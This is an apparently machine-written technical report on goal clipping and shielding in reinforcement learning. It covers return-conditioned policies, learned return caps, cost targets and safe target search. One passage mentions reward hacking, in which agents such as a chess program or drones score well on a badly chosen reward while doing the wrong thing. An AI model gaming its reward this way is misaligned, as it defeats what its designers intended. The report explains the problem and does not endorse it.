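# Goal clipping and shielding: restricting AI systems to achievable or safe outcomes

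## What goal clipping and shielding do

Goal clipping is a technique from machine learning and control engineering for systems that act over time towards a goal someone sets. A separate step checks the requested goal before the system pursues it and, if the goal looks unachievable or unsafe, substitutes the best or nearest goal that passes. Shielding applies a similar check later, to each action the system is about to take. Both can be added to a finished system without changing the part that learned the task.

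### States, actions, rewards and goals

Most work on the subject uses terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting and receiving numerical feedback. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* illustrates them with a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The agent is the program that makes the robot's decisions. The environment is everything the agent cannot change at will, including the robot's own motors. A state describes the situation at one moment, and in this example the battery is either high or low. An action is a choice available to the agent. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the battery is low, go home and recharge. Each action leads to a new state and a reward, which is a single number. The reward is 1 for each can and −3 if the battery runs flat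 and someone has to rescue the robot.

A Markov decision process is the full mathematical description of such a problem. It consists of the states, actions, rewards, and the probability of every next state and reward given the current state and action. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that affects the future. For example, the risk that searching will drain a low battery doesn't depend on how the battery got low.

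A policy is the rule by which the agent picks its actions. For each state, it may name one action or give each action a probability. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, which is a stretch of activity with a definite end, such as one game or one trip through a maze. Many authors use a discount factor to make later rewards count for less. A value function gives the expected return from a state under a particular policy. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, uses the example of a drone that relays wireless traffic to show why value and reward differ. Hovering over a crowd of users earns a high immediate reward, but when the battery is low, the better long-term choice may be to leave them and recharge.

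A goal-conditioned policy takes the goal as a second input, so it can serve many goals, whereas an ordinary policy serves one fixed reward. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) writes it as π(a | s, g), the probability of action a in state s when the goal is g. In *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), an influential early paper on training such policies, each goal is a yes-or-no test on states, and the agent succeeds by reaching any state that passes. The test may concern only part of the state, such as a robot's position along one axis. A goal can also be a number. In upside-down reinforcement learning, which *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) lists among the early examples of the approach, the policy is given the return it should obtain. Goal clipping depends on the fact that, in every variant, whoever controls g can redirect the system without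 retraining it.

### On the goal or on the action

A restriction can act on the goal before the policy receives it, or on the action before it takes effect. Jeong and Bajcsy (2024), in *Robots that Suggest Safe Alternatives*, explain the difference with the example of a friend who asks for a mug from the top kitchen shelf. Someone who would probably drop the mug changes the goal by offering a cup from the lower shelf instead. A restriction on actions would keep the mug as the goal but change how the arm moves, perhaps stopping it short of the shelf.

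Safety filter is the established general term for a method that restricts a system's actions. A shield removes or replaces actions that break a stated specification, and a control barrier function limits the action at each moment so that the system stays inside a safe region. The literature has no single name for restricting goals. Jeong and Bajcsy write of safe control "in goal space". *Energy-Based Policy Orchestration* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the commands that a humanoid robot's controllers receive and calls this goal refinement. In control engineering, a closely related method called a reference governor moderates the command before it reaches a controller. This report uses "goal clipping" for all of these methods of restricting goals.

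Jeong and Bajcsy's main argument for filtering goals is that people can read a goal and accept or refuse it, whereas a small correction to a joint velocity means nothing to most users. But checking a goal requires predicting a whole course of behaviour before it begins. Checking an action involves only what is about to happen, and it can provide a precise guarantee. *CS-Pi* (2026), a method for robot policies that output short sequences of actions, ends with a step that moves any unacceptable action into the acceptable set. Every executed action then lies in that set, provided that the set is not empty and the computation is exact. In one hardware layout, this step had to intervene on 91 of 1,879 sequences. The guarantee covers only the actions, so a robot can satisfy it and still never finish its task.

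Whether something counts as a goal or an action also depends on which level of the system is being described. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a bioreactor, a vat of nutrients and bacteria, whose agent chooses target temperatures and stirring rates. Lower-level controllers then operate the heating elements and motors to reach those targets. A single limit on the target temperature therefore both restricts the upper agent's actions and clips the lower-level controller's goal.

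### Two forms of clipping

The simplest form handles a single number. Given a requested value x, the step passes on

min(max(x, lower), upper).

The inner part raises x to the lower limit if x is below that limit, and the outer part lowers the result to the upper limit if the result is above it. Values between the limits are unchanged.

Suppose the operator of a delivery robot asks for 100 parcels a day. A learned model estimates that the robot can deliver at most 70, and a safety rule allows at most 55. The upper limit is the smaller of these, and the lower limit is zero. Clipping the request to this range gives min(max(100, 0), 55) = 55, which the policy receives as its goal. If the operator had asked for 40, the policy would have received 40.

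If the safety rule is removed and the robot can actually deliver only 60 parcels, clipping to the model's estimate of 70 still lowers the goal from 100 to 70, which is ten more than the robot can deliver. The robot fails even though the clipping arithmetic was correct, an error called a false pass. An estimate of 50 would have caused the opposite error, a false block, and the robot would have delivered ten fewer parcels than it could. An overestimate can do harm only when no stricter limit applies. The 55-parcel rule made the estimate of 70 harmless because it was below both that estimate and the robot's true capacity.

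Clipping the target to 55 does not limit the day's deliveries to 55, because the target is only an input to the policy. *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (2025) reports three sample runs in a simulated maze, with target returns of 10, 40 and 80 and actual returns of 37.80, 46.85 and 80.16. Higher targets brought higher returns, as the method intends, but the run with the lowest target overshot it by almost 28. If 55 parcels is a hard ceiling, a separate mechanism has to stop the robot after the fifty-fifth.

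Many goals are not single numbers. A goal may be a point on a floor, the pose of a hand or an object on a table, and then "too high" has no meaning. The second form, projection, picks the acceptable goal closest to the requested one:

g′ = the goal g in the acceptable set that minimizes d(g, g_requested),

where d is a measure of distance that the designer chooses. When the goal is one number and the acceptable values form an unbroken range, projection and the scalar clip give the same answer. They part company when the acceptable set has holes. Ask a robot to stop at a point in the middle of a table: clipping each coordinate to the dimensions of the room leaves the point where it was, while projection moves it to the nearest stretch of clear floor. Projection needs two things that the scalar clip does not, a sensible d and a way to search the acceptable set. It also has no answer when that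 set is empty, and in that case the robot in Jeong and Bajcsy's scheme asks the user for a new goal.

Some systems replace the hard boundary with a score. Ye and colleagues estimate two probabilities for each candidate goal: the chance that the humanoid avoids falls and other failures for the next second, and the chance that, if it does, it ends up within tolerance of the planner's target. Their system looks for the goal with the highest product. With invented figures, a command that copies the target exactly might score 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72, and a slightly slower walk 0.98 × 0.78 = 0.76, so the system would choose the slower walk. The system still applies a cut-off, adjusting a goal only if the predicted chance of avoiding failure is at least 0.9 to begin with. If the current controller stays below 0.9, the system can switch to another one.

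### Achievable and safe, known and learned

The parcel example has one limit on how many parcels the robot can deliver and another on how many it can deliver safely. If the true maximum is 60 and the safety limit is 55, a request for 58 is achievable but unsafe. If a wider route raises the safety limit to 80, a request for 70 is safe but unachievable, and the robot returns with ten parcels undelivered. Jeong and Bajcsy test for both conditions at once. In their simulated driving task, a goal passes only if the vehicle gets within half a metre of it and never touches a wall on the way, so a vehicle that circled forever on open floor would fail the test despite being safe.

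Authors use the word "feasible" for both achievable and safe outcomes. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) calls a state feasible if some policy can satisfy the safety constraint at every later step. Formally, it takes the largest violation that ever occurs under each policy and requires the smallest of these values to be zero or less. This definition does not require reaching a goal. Ye and colleagues likewise use "feasibility" for the predicted chance of not failing, and they treat closeness to the target separately. In the chapters that follow, "feasible" means achievable, and the "safe set" contains the states from which a system can keep avoiding safety violations.

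Whether an outcome is achievable also depends on the robot's policy, its hardware and how quickly its surroundings change. The feasible set contains every outcome that some available policy could bring about, but a robot can only use the policy it has, so Jeong and Bajcsy judge each goal against the robot's own policy. *Grounding Generative Policies in Physics* (2026) points out that an arm's controller may be unable to carry out a motion even when the motion is within the arm's reach and avoids every obstacle. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI* that a target that was geometrically right can be out of date before the robot gets to it, because the world keeps moving while the robot computes.

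A person can write either limit in advance, or a model can learn it. In the parcel example, someone wrote the safety limit and a model learned the limit on what is achievable.

| | Known in advance | Learned from data |
|---|---|---|
| Achievable | The reach of an arm, computed from its geometry | The model's figure of 70 parcels |
| Safe | The rule of 55 parcels | Ye and colleagues' predicted chance of avoiding a fall |

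A system can combine known and learned limits. Ye and colleagues keep each command within fixed bounds and, inside those bounds, rely on a model they trained on simulated runs labeled as failures or successes. A known limit is wrong if the person who set it made a mistake or circumstances have changed, while a learned limit can be wrong wherever the training data were thin, which is where unusual requests tend to fall.

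### Why designers want such a step

One reason is that learned policies behave unpredictably on requests unlike their training data. Jeong and Bajcsy trained a driving policy on 50 demonstrations for each of three goals along the end of a corridor, at positions −3, 0 and 3. Given a goal at position 2, the policy would have steered the vehicle into a wall. That goal lay between two training goals, so clipping goals to the range from −3 to 3 would have allowed it. Detecting the problem requires checking how the policy behaves for that particular goal.

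The usual worry about numerical targets is that a request will exceed anything in the data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a target return far above the recorded ones as a demand for extrapolation, which the training objective does not constrain. But in experiments reported in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a different work from Bista's book, the targets that gave the best performance on a standard set of nine control tasks were usually higher than the data's maximum, so clipping to that maximum would usually have ruled them out. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) found that higher targets generally helped within a reasonable range and that extreme ones could hurt. There is probably a point beyond which raising the target harms performance, but the highest recorded return is a poor estimate of that point.

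The other reason is that pursuing an extreme target can itself cause harm, for example by leading a system to gamble. Suppose a shortcut lets the delivery robot finish 90 parcels on one day in ten but only 20 on the others, an average of 27. The ordinary route reliably gives 60. A policy that learned from past days which actions went with a result of 90 will take the shortcut when someone asks for 90. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* reports earlier findings that such policies "count on luck" when the requested return is very high.

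A target can also leave out something that matters. Bista warns of reward hacking, in which an agent finds behaviour that scores well but is wrong in practice. For example, drones may waste energy if their reward puts too much weight on service quality. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes the same problem in a chess program that is rewarded for capturing pieces and learns to capture them even if it loses the game. Both agents maximize a badly chosen reward, and neither has a target that is set too high. Extending these cases to a robot that drives recklessly to deliver 100 parcels is therefore an inference, though a natural one. A lower target weakens the push towards reckless driving but doesn't rule it out, since a robot can also run a red light on its way to 55 parcels, and preventing that takes a restriction on its actions.

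## Limiting a requested return to what is achievable

When a policy takes a target return as input, goal clipping only requires capping that number, but choosing the cap is difficult. Researchers first used one fixed maximum for a whole environment and later trained models to estimate a maximum for each state. Neither kind of cap accounts for whether a high return came from good actions or luck.

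### Policies that take a return as input

Many reinforcement learning methods predict each action's return and then pick the action with the highest prediction. In *Training Agents Using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019) instead trained a network to take the desired return as an input and output an action. At each step, the network receives the state and a command that specifies the return to obtain and the number of steps in which to obtain it.

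Training uses past episodes and requires no judgement about which actions were good. Suppose a recorded episode brought rewards of 3, −1 and 5. Its first action becomes an example of how to get 7 in three steps, its second an example of how to get 4 in two, and its third an example of how to get 5 in one. The network learns to output the recorded action for each state and command. In a small environment, one could instead count the recorded stretches that started in state s, lasted h steps and returned d, and calculate the fraction that began with action a. The network approximates that fraction and also produces estimates for combinations of state and command that were never recorded.

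The 2019 algorithm alternates between training and collecting new episodes, keeping only the best episodes so far. To aim a little higher, it picks the next target at random between M and M + S, where M and S are the mean and standard deviation of the returns from a handful of the best episodes. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that a fully trained agent may follow low targets unreliably because it encountered them only early in training. Clipping lowers targets, so a cap far below the agent's usual returns can produce a command that the agent no longer follows well.

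Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, applied the idea to fixed datasets, with no new episodes, using the type of network that underlies language models. The network takes the return still to come, the state and the action from each of the last few dozen steps and predicts the next action. They tested it on three simulated robots, with three datasets each, from D4RL, a standard collection of recorded data. On a scale where 100 is expert performance, it averaged 74.7, against 63.9 for conservative Q-learning, which estimates the value of actions. But in a later comparison by Zhuang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Reinformer*, conservative Q-learning scored higher, with a total of 698.5 over the nine datasets against 672.6 for Decision Transformer. Both return-conditioned methods are now mainly of historical interest, but later ones kept their way of handling the target.

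### The fixed cap

During an episode the target has to change as rewards arrive. Both methods use the same rule:

new target = old target − reward received.

If a policy has a target of 200 and receives a reward of 30, its new target is 170. The 2019 method also reduces the remaining steps by one. As long as rewards are zero or positive, a target that starts within the achievable range never rises above its starting value.

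Negative rewards break this pattern. If the policy has a target of 200 and receives −100, the subtraction gives 300. The arithmetic is right, since an agent that is 100 down does need 300 more to finish at 200. But if no state in the environment offers more than 250, the network now has a command unlike anything in its training data. Srivastava and colleagues therefore capped the result:

new target = min(old target − reward received, maximum return).

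In the example, the clip resets 300 to 250. The agent can then finish with at most 150, so the clip lowers the original request by 50, and whoever made the request gets no notice of the change.

The paper presents this as an implementation detail. It applies the cap only when evaluating a finished agent, not during training, and among the common benchmarks it reports the problem only in LunarLander, in which a simulated spacecraft has to land. Chen and colleagues' published pseudocode performs the subtraction without a cap. Both papers therefore provide little evidence on how much the cap improves results.

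A fixed maximum also doesn't change with the agent's situation. If the spacecraft has tipped over and can gain at most 40 more points, a cap of 250 still allows a target of 250. Srivastava and colleagues assumed that returns like those already seen were repeatable with high probability. They noted that this assumption fails in arbitrarily random environments, where a designer may have to model which commands are valid in each state, and they left that modeling to future work.

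### A maximum for each state

Later methods learn such a model, mainly so that a policy can combine the start of one recorded episode with the end of another, which researchers call stitching. Zhuang and colleagues illustrate the need for stitching with a small maze. One recorded episode runs from the start to a junction and then to a dead end, for a return of 0. Another begins elsewhere, passes through the same junction and reaches the goal, for a return of 1. If the target is 0, the agent goes to the junction, where the target is still 0, and then to the dead end. A target of 1 is no better, because no recorded episode from the start returned 1, and the agent may enter a trap with a return of −1.

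The agent needs a target of 0 at the start and 1 at the junction. Zhuang and colleagues' system, Reinformer, produces such targets by predicting the highest recorded return from each situation, and then chooses an action to match the prediction. It makes a new prediction at every step instead of subtracting rewards from the previous target, so negative rewards can't raise its target.

*How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* applies the same principle in its method, R²CSL. For each state and time step, R²CSL estimates the largest return that followed in the data and uses it as the policy's target. In a deterministic environment, where the same action in the same state always has the same result, this policy does at least as well as any policy whose target starts at a recorded return and falls by each reward received.

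*Elastic Decision Transformer* (Wu, Wang and Hamaya, 2023) had earlier used a learned maximum for a different purpose, to choose how much history the model uses. When a Decision Transformer's history includes a poor start, it tends to predict a poor continuation, because poor starts were followed by poor continuations in the training data. The system therefore tries several lengths of history, estimates the highest achievable return for each and keeps the length with the highest estimate. In the maze, dropping the steps that led to the junction would make the better continuation available. Picking the highest of many estimates also tends to favour overestimates, which a later chapter discusses. Wu and colleagues considered using the estimate directly as the target return but found it conservative, so they sample the target from a distribution weighted towards higher returns, which they report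 led to better actions.

Reinformer and R²CSL replace the user's requested return with the learned maximum instead of clipping it, as if every user had asked for an unlimited return. Clipping would take one more operation, min(requested return, learned maximum), so that a user who asked for less than the maximum would get a lower target. The experiments test only the unlimited case.

The learned maximum also reflects only recorded returns, which can be lower than what is achievable. At the start of the maze the estimate is 0, although the agent can reach the goal and obtain 1. Clipping to this estimate would turn a valid request for 1 into 0, which is a false block. An extension of R²CSL corrects this by passing good returns backwards through the data. At each step of a recorded episode, it compares the return that followed with the reward plus the best return recorded from the next state,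 and keeps the larger. If both maze episodes reached the junction at the same time step, one backward pass would carry the 1 from the junction to the start. In a deterministic environment with episodes of H steps, H − 1 passes are enough to match the best policy that uses only actions found in the data.

### Expectiles and quantiles

In a small environment, one can look up the highest recorded return from a state. With continuous states, the same state rarely recurs, so a network has to estimate the maximum from similar states. Ordinary regression would estimate the mean return, but two variants push the estimate upwards by penalizing guesses that are too low more heavily than those that are too high.

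Expectile regression weights the squared error between a guess e and a recorded return x, so the loss is α(x − e)² when x is above the guess and (1 − α)(x − e)² when x is below it. Setting α to 0.5 gives the mean, and values closer to 1 move the guess towards the maximum. Quantile regression applies the same two weights to the plain distance |x − e|. Its best guess is the value with a fraction α of the returns at or below it.

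The difference shows in a state from which 90 per cent of recorded episodes returned 0 and 10 per cent returned 10. The 0.9-expectile is the point where the weighted errors above and below the guess balance:

0.9 × 0.1 × (10 − e) = 0.1 × 0.9 × e, so e = 5.

No episode from this state returned 5. The 0.95-quantile is 10, because 90 per cent of the returns are zeros and the rest are tens. Raising α brings the expectile closer to 10, with 9.17 at α = 0.99 and 9.91 at α = 0.999, but it never reaches 10.

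Zhuang and colleagues prove that the expectile never exceeds the highest recorded return, and they conclude that the policy will not receive targets outside its data. That conclusion is too strong, because a target can be below the maximum and still never occur in the data. In the example above, a policy that has seen only returns of 0 and 10 has no examples of what to do when the target is 5. R²CSL's analysis concludes that expectiles can produce such targets, which is compatible with Zhuang and colleagues' proof but not with their conclusion.

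*How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* proves that, given enough data, the quantile estimate leads to the same policy as the true recorded maximum. The theorem assumes that the environment is deterministic and that different actions from the same state never lead to equal returns. It also requires α to be above 1 − c/2, where c is the smallest share of episodes from any state that achieve the best return. If c is 10 per cent, α must exceed 0.95. The exact quantile in the example already jumps to 10 just above 0.9, but the extra margin allows for sampling error. The amount of data in the guarantee can grow with 1/c², so a best return that is ten times rarer may require a hundred times as many episodes.

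An experiment in a simulated maze showed the same pattern. When 10 per cent of the recorded episodes reached the goal, the agent learned to stitch with α at 0.95 but failed at 0.85. When only 1 per cent reached it, the agent succeeded at 0.99 and failed at 0.90. Expectiles and quantiles succeeded and failed at the same settings, so the expectile's bias did not visibly hurt performance in this test.

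### Scores with and without the learned maximum

In the most direct comparison, Zhuang and colleagues trained Reinformer in the usual way, then replaced its predicted maximum returns with a starting target equal to the highest return in the dataset. They tested both versions on AntMaze, in which a four-legged robot crosses a maze and receives a reward only at the goal. The version using predictions did 19.43 per cent better on two mazes whose data included complete routes, and 70.03 per cent better on two where the agent had to stitch routes together. The second gain was from a low base, since Reinformer's best scores on those two mazes were 13.2 and 10.6, while implicit Q-learning, a conventional method that estimates values, reached 78.5 and 83.5.

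R²CSL compares its learned maximum with fixed starting targets on the nine D4RL robot datasets, using a simpler return-conditioned policy called RvS. Each fixed target is a fraction of the way from a random policy's return to an expert's. The table gives results for three of the datasets and the total for all nine.

| Target | HalfCheetah, medium | HalfCheetah, medium-replay | Walker2d, medium-expert | Total of nine |
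|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.7 | 43.10 | 15.24 | 65.06 | 490.62 |
| Fixed at 0.9 | 36.78 | 9.59 | 69.23 | 523.66 |
| Fixed at 1.1 | 25.47 | 5.17 | 106.22 | 502.68 |
| Learned, 0.99-expectile | 42.09 | 38.07 | 101.03 | 587.61 |
| Learned, 0.99-quantile | 42.24 | 38.71 | 105.18 | 601.91 |

No single fraction suits every dataset, while the learned maximum adapts to each one. A target above expert level lowered HalfCheetah's score by 40 per cent on the medium data, which came from a policy about a third as good as an expert. But such a target raised Walker2d's score by more than half when the data included expert episodes.

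Much of its advantage, however, comes from not needing tuning. Picking the best of the three fixed targets separately for every dataset would give a total of 587.23, almost the same as with the expectile. The quantile would still lead by about 15 points, but only because it leads by 23 on HalfCheetah medium-replay. On the other eight datasets combined, the tuned fixed targets score higher. Avoiding tuning is still useful, because finding the best fixed targets means trying each one in the real environment, which is often impractical.

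The gain is smaller with a stronger policy. On the same nine datasets, adding the learned maximum to Decision Transformer raised the total from 672.6 to about 688. The improvement was larger on the four AntMaze datasets, from 112.2 to 141.0 with expectiles and 138.6 with quantiles.

The size of the Elastic Decision Transformer's improvement over Decision Transformer depends on which baseline scores are used. Wu and colleagues report an average of 63.4 on six datasets, against 52.5 for their own runs of Decision Transformer. Chen and colleagues' published Decision Transformer scores for datasets of the same names average 61.7, which would reduce the improvement from 11 points to less than 2. The evidence that choosing the history length helps is stronger, because it comes from comparisons within one system. Over eight datasets, the total score was 570.3 with the variable length, 507.6 with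 a fixed length of 20 steps, and 483.9 with a fixed length of 5.

Results for extreme values of α are mixed. Raising α from 0.99 to 0.999 left R²CSL's expectile total almost unchanged, at 586.03. According to the paper's text, the quantile version did not improve further either, but the paper's table shows its total rising from 601.91 to 623.29. Most of that rise came from two datasets. On a third, the score fell and its standard deviation almost tripled, to 30.77. Zhuang and colleagues found that at 0.999, Reinformer overestimated the returns it would get on one HalfCheetah dataset without hurting performance there, but that performance could decline on the mazes.

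They also report a false pass in a simulated kitchen with four subtasks, where one run of Reinformer completed only two. The predicted return stayed high to the end, although it should have fallen as finishing became less likely. The model had learned what the best recorded episodes achieved from similar situations, but this policy could not match them.

### When a high return was luck

The highest recorded return is a sensible target only if the actions that led to it will lead to it again. Suppose action A always returns 10, while action B returns 20 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. A policy that aims for the best observed return, here 20, chooses B, even though B returns only 2 on average. Clipping the request to the best observed return does not prevent this, because 20 was observed.

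The result here is the opposite of what R²CSL guarantees. A policy with a fixed target of 10 chooses A and earns 10, while the policy with the learned maximum chooses B and earns 2. The paper acknowledges that in random environments its method can converge to a policy arbitrarily far from the best one. It calls this a fundamental limitation of methods of this type and leaves it as an open problem.

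Adjusting α can't solve this problem in general. If one in ten episodes from a state returns 10, a tenth of the recorded agents may have known how to get that return, in which case it is the right target and α should be high. But it is equally possible that all the agents took the same gamble and a tenth of them won. The returns have the same distribution in both cases, so any estimate based on returns alone is also the same.

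Clipping to the best expected return does separate actions A and B in the example. Their average returns are 10 and 2, so the cap is 10. A request for 20 is clipped to 10, and the policy chooses A because only A ever returned 10. This cap requires an estimate of each action's average return, which conventional value-based methods learn and upside-down reinforcement learning was designed to avoid.

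Capping the requested return at the best expected return can still fail. Suppose action A returns 5 or 15 with equal probability, and action B returns 10 one time in ten and otherwise 0. The best expected return is 10, from A, but only B ever returns exactly 10. A policy that matches the target exactly will therefore choose B, whose average return is 1. The cap works reliably only when the better action's returns cluster around their average.

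Q-learning Decision Transformer moves toward this by replacing the recorded returns in its training data with learned value estimates. Wu and colleagues list its average score on their six robot datasets as 45.5, below Decision Transformer's 52.5, but Zhuang and colleagues list it at 101.6 over three mazes, above Decision Transformer's 85.5. Neither set of tasks isolates the effect of luck.

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* analyses a policy that copies the actions from episodes counted as successes. If success corresponds to the true objective, exact copying can never lower the success rate, although it may barely raise it. For example, if two actions succeed 49.5 and 50.5 per cent of the time and the starting policy uses them equally, copying successes raises the overall rate from 50 to 50.005 per cent. This closes 1 per cent of the gap to always choosing the better action.

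For numerical returns, success corresponds to the true objective if each episode counts as a success with a probability proportional to its return. A more common approach is to count every return above a threshold, which changes the objective. The original A and B, used equally often in the data, show the effect of each choice:

| What counts as success | How often the new policy chooses A | Average return |
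|---|---|---|
| (the recorded behaviour) | 50% | 6.00 |
| Probability proportional to return | 83% | 8.67 |
| Any return above 5 | 91% | 9.27 |
| Any return above 10 | 0% | 2.00 |

The moderate threshold does better than the faithful rule because it separates the actions more sharply. The high threshold selects the gamble. The 2026 analysis finds the same pattern with 100 actions, of which 99 have widely varying returns that average 0.5 and one reliably returns about 0.9. Performance improves as the threshold rises through a moderate range, but past a certain point it drops below that of the recorded behaviour. A cap on the requested return could keep a policy out of that higher range, but where to set the cap depends on how the returns vary.

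Some failures remain even when every request is achievable. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that repeatedly train on their own episodes. Its example has two possible goals, to end in state 0 or in state 1, and two actions. In one version, the first action leads to state 0 with probability 0.6 and to state 1 otherwise, and the second action does the reverse. The best policy picks the action more likely to reach the requested state and succeeds 60 per cent of the time.

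Suppose the agent starts with this best policy and receives each goal equally often. Training labels every episode with the state it actually reached. Of the episodes that ended in state 0, 60 per cent used the first action, and 40 per cent used the second and got there by accident. The retrained policy copies those proportions, so its success rate falls to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 per cent. Further rounds of training don't change that rate, and the paper's simulation with 10,000 episodes per round gave the same result. The paper also proves that if two goals call for different actions in the last step, and every action has some chance of reaching either goal, the policies cannot converge to the best one.

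This drop is consistent with the guarantee that copying successes never makes things worse, because the guarantee compares the new policy with the behaviour that produced the data. Data pooled from both goals contain each action half the time, and acting that way reaches either goal in 50 per cent of episodes. The new policy's 52 per cent is better than that, though worse than the agent's earlier 60 per cent. Clipping would not have helped, because both goals were achievable from the start.

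## Setting reward and safety-cost targets together

Many tasks have a second total to control besides the return. In a constrained problem, each step has a cost as well as a reward. The cost is zero or more and measures something unwanted, such as a collision or time above a speed limit. The costs of an episode add up to its safety cost, and the aim is to

maximize average return, subject to average safety cost ≤ κ,

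where κ is the limit. The limit applies only to the average, so with κ at 20, a policy may cost nothing in nine episodes and 200 in the tenth.

### One policy with two targets

Most earlier methods for learning such policies from recorded data fixed the limit before training, so each new limit required retraining. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) made the limit an input by giving a Decision Transformer a target cost as well as a target return. After each step, the agent subtracts the cost incurred from the target cost and the reward received from the target return. Newer work such as *CORMA* (2026), a method for handling several constraints at once, still builds on this scheme.

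The older methods were also sensitive to errors in estimating cost. They compared estimated cost with a fixed number during training, so an estimate that was slightly too low could produce an unsafe policy, and one that was too high could produce an overcautious one. Errors in estimated returns can matter less, since adding 10 to every estimate doesn't change which policy looks best. Constrained Decision Transformer doesn't need to estimate cost this way, but its actual cost may not match its target. Subtracting each cost from the target can also push the target outside the data, as it can with returns. If the target is 10 and the policy incurs a cost of 12, the new target is −2, which no recorded episode can match.

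### When two achievable targets conflict

Suppose the delivery robot has three routes, and near misses with pedestrians count as its safety cost.

| Route | Parcels | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Side streets | 40 | 2 |
| Mixed | 55 | 10 |
| Main road | 70 | 20 |

An operator asks for 70 parcels with at most 10 near misses. The main road meets the parcel target and the other two routes meet the near-miss target, but no route meets both.

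Lowering the reward target to 55 keeps the robot within the safety limit, because it can then take the mixed route. Raising the cost target to 20 gets all 70 parcels delivered but breaks the limit. Refusing the request also keeps the robot within the limit, provided that a parked robot causes no near misses, but delivers nothing. If the limit were 1, no route would satisfy it, and refusal would be the only safe response.

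Projecting the request onto the nearest achievable pair would give the wrong answer here. The main road is 10 units from the request and the mixed route is 15, so plain distance favours the route that breaks the limit. A clipping step that preserves the limit has to hold the cost fixed and adjust only the return:

new reward target = min(requested return, best return with cost ≤ κ).

Liu and colleagues call the best such return in a dataset its Pareto frontier, PF(κ). In the table, PF(10) is 55. They subtract from it the best return among episodes with a safety cost of κ or more, here 70. The result is −15, so a policy that only maximizes return will probably break the limit. When the difference was large and positive, they found that ordinary methods could be safe without considering safety cost. Treating the frontier as achievable assumes that a policy can reproduce every recorded episode,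 so one lucky episode can set the frontier too high.

Constrained Decision Transformer gives the cost target priority through its training data instead of calculating a clipped target. Liu and colleagues add examples that link an infeasible pair of reward and cost targets to the safe episode with the highest return. In the delivery example, a request for 70 parcels and 10 near misses would appear with the actions of the mixed route. The network may learn to act as if it had received a clipped target, but no separate step checks whether it does.

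### Actual costs above and below the target

*A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) tested how closely Constrained Decision Transformer follows its cost target. The paper set the return target to the highest return in the data and the cost target to the limit. Both targets often can't be met together when the highest-return episodes in the data broke the limit. The table gives the results for seven of the nine simulated tasks, converted from multiples of the limit into costs.

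| Task | Actual cost, target 20 | Actual cost, target 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Ant-Circle | 44.6 | 31.6 |
| Drone-Circle | 22.4 | 40.0 |
| Ant-Run | 18.0 | 44.0 |
| Car-Circle | 19.6 | 39.6 |
| Hopper-Velocity | 2.4 | 22.4 |
| HalfCheetah-Velocity | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Walker2d-Velocity | 0.2 | 0.0 |

In Car-Circle, the policy followed both targets closely. In Ant-Circle, where a four-legged robot runs in circles and incurs costs for leaving a safe region, the actual cost was more than twice the target of 20. Doubling the cost target lowered the actual cost, even though the policy and the requested return were the same. In the last two tasks, the robots made the opposite error and used almost none of their cost allowance.

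A cost target, like a target return, is only an input to the policy. Setting it equal to the safety limit works only if the policy is accurate for that combination of return and cost targets.

### Searching for a pair that works

Wachi and colleagues' remedy, Provably Lifetime Safe RL (PLS), keeps the trained policy fixed and searches for better targets while the policy runs in its real environment. The search has six steps:

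1. Start with a cautious pair of targets that the operator knows to be safe. For Ant-Circle, the starting range had cost targets from 0 to 5.
2. Run the policy with the chosen pair for 20 episodes and average the returns and costs.
3. Update two statistical models, one that predicts the average return for every candidate pair and one that predicts the average cost.
4. Approve the pairs whose predicted cost, plus a safety margin, stays within the limit.
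5. Among approved pairs that could help to extend the approved set, try the one with the most uncertain cost. Repeat from step 2 until little uncertainty remains.
6. Switch to trying the approved pair with the highest optimistic estimate of return, and finally keep one pair for long-term use.

The models are Gaussian processes, which estimate an unknown function from a few noisy measurements. For each pair of targets, they give a mean prediction and a standard deviation, which is small near pairs already tried and larger elsewhere. The safety margin is the standard deviation multiplied by

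√(2 ln(m j² π² / 6Δ)),

where m is the number of candidate pairs, j is the round and Δ is the allowed probability of failure. With 100 candidates and Δ at 5 per cent, the multiplier is about 4 in the first round and 5 in the tenth. If the limit is 20 and the predicted cost is 12, a pair passes in the first round with a standard deviation of 1.5, because 12 + 4 × 1.5 = 18. It fails with a standard deviation of 2.5, which gives 22.

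The main theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − Δ, every pair the search tries has an average cost within the limit. It assumes a safe starting pair, a Gaussian process that correctly describes both the policy's costs and the measurement noise, and a known bound, L, on how fast the cost can change as the targets change. The guarantee covers average costs, so single episodes may still exceed the limit. A second theorem shows that the search finds nearly the best pair it can safely reach from the start, though the policy itself may not be nearly the best one.

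The experiments depart from these assumptions by setting L to zero. With that value, the published approval rule would accept every candidate as soon as one passed, so the program presumably checked the predicted bound for each pair directly. That check is still sound if the Gaussian process is right. But the experiments also used the same settings for how quickly costs vary in all nine tasks, and those settings are unlikely to fit every task equally well. Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that a few unsafe deployments may occur in practice.

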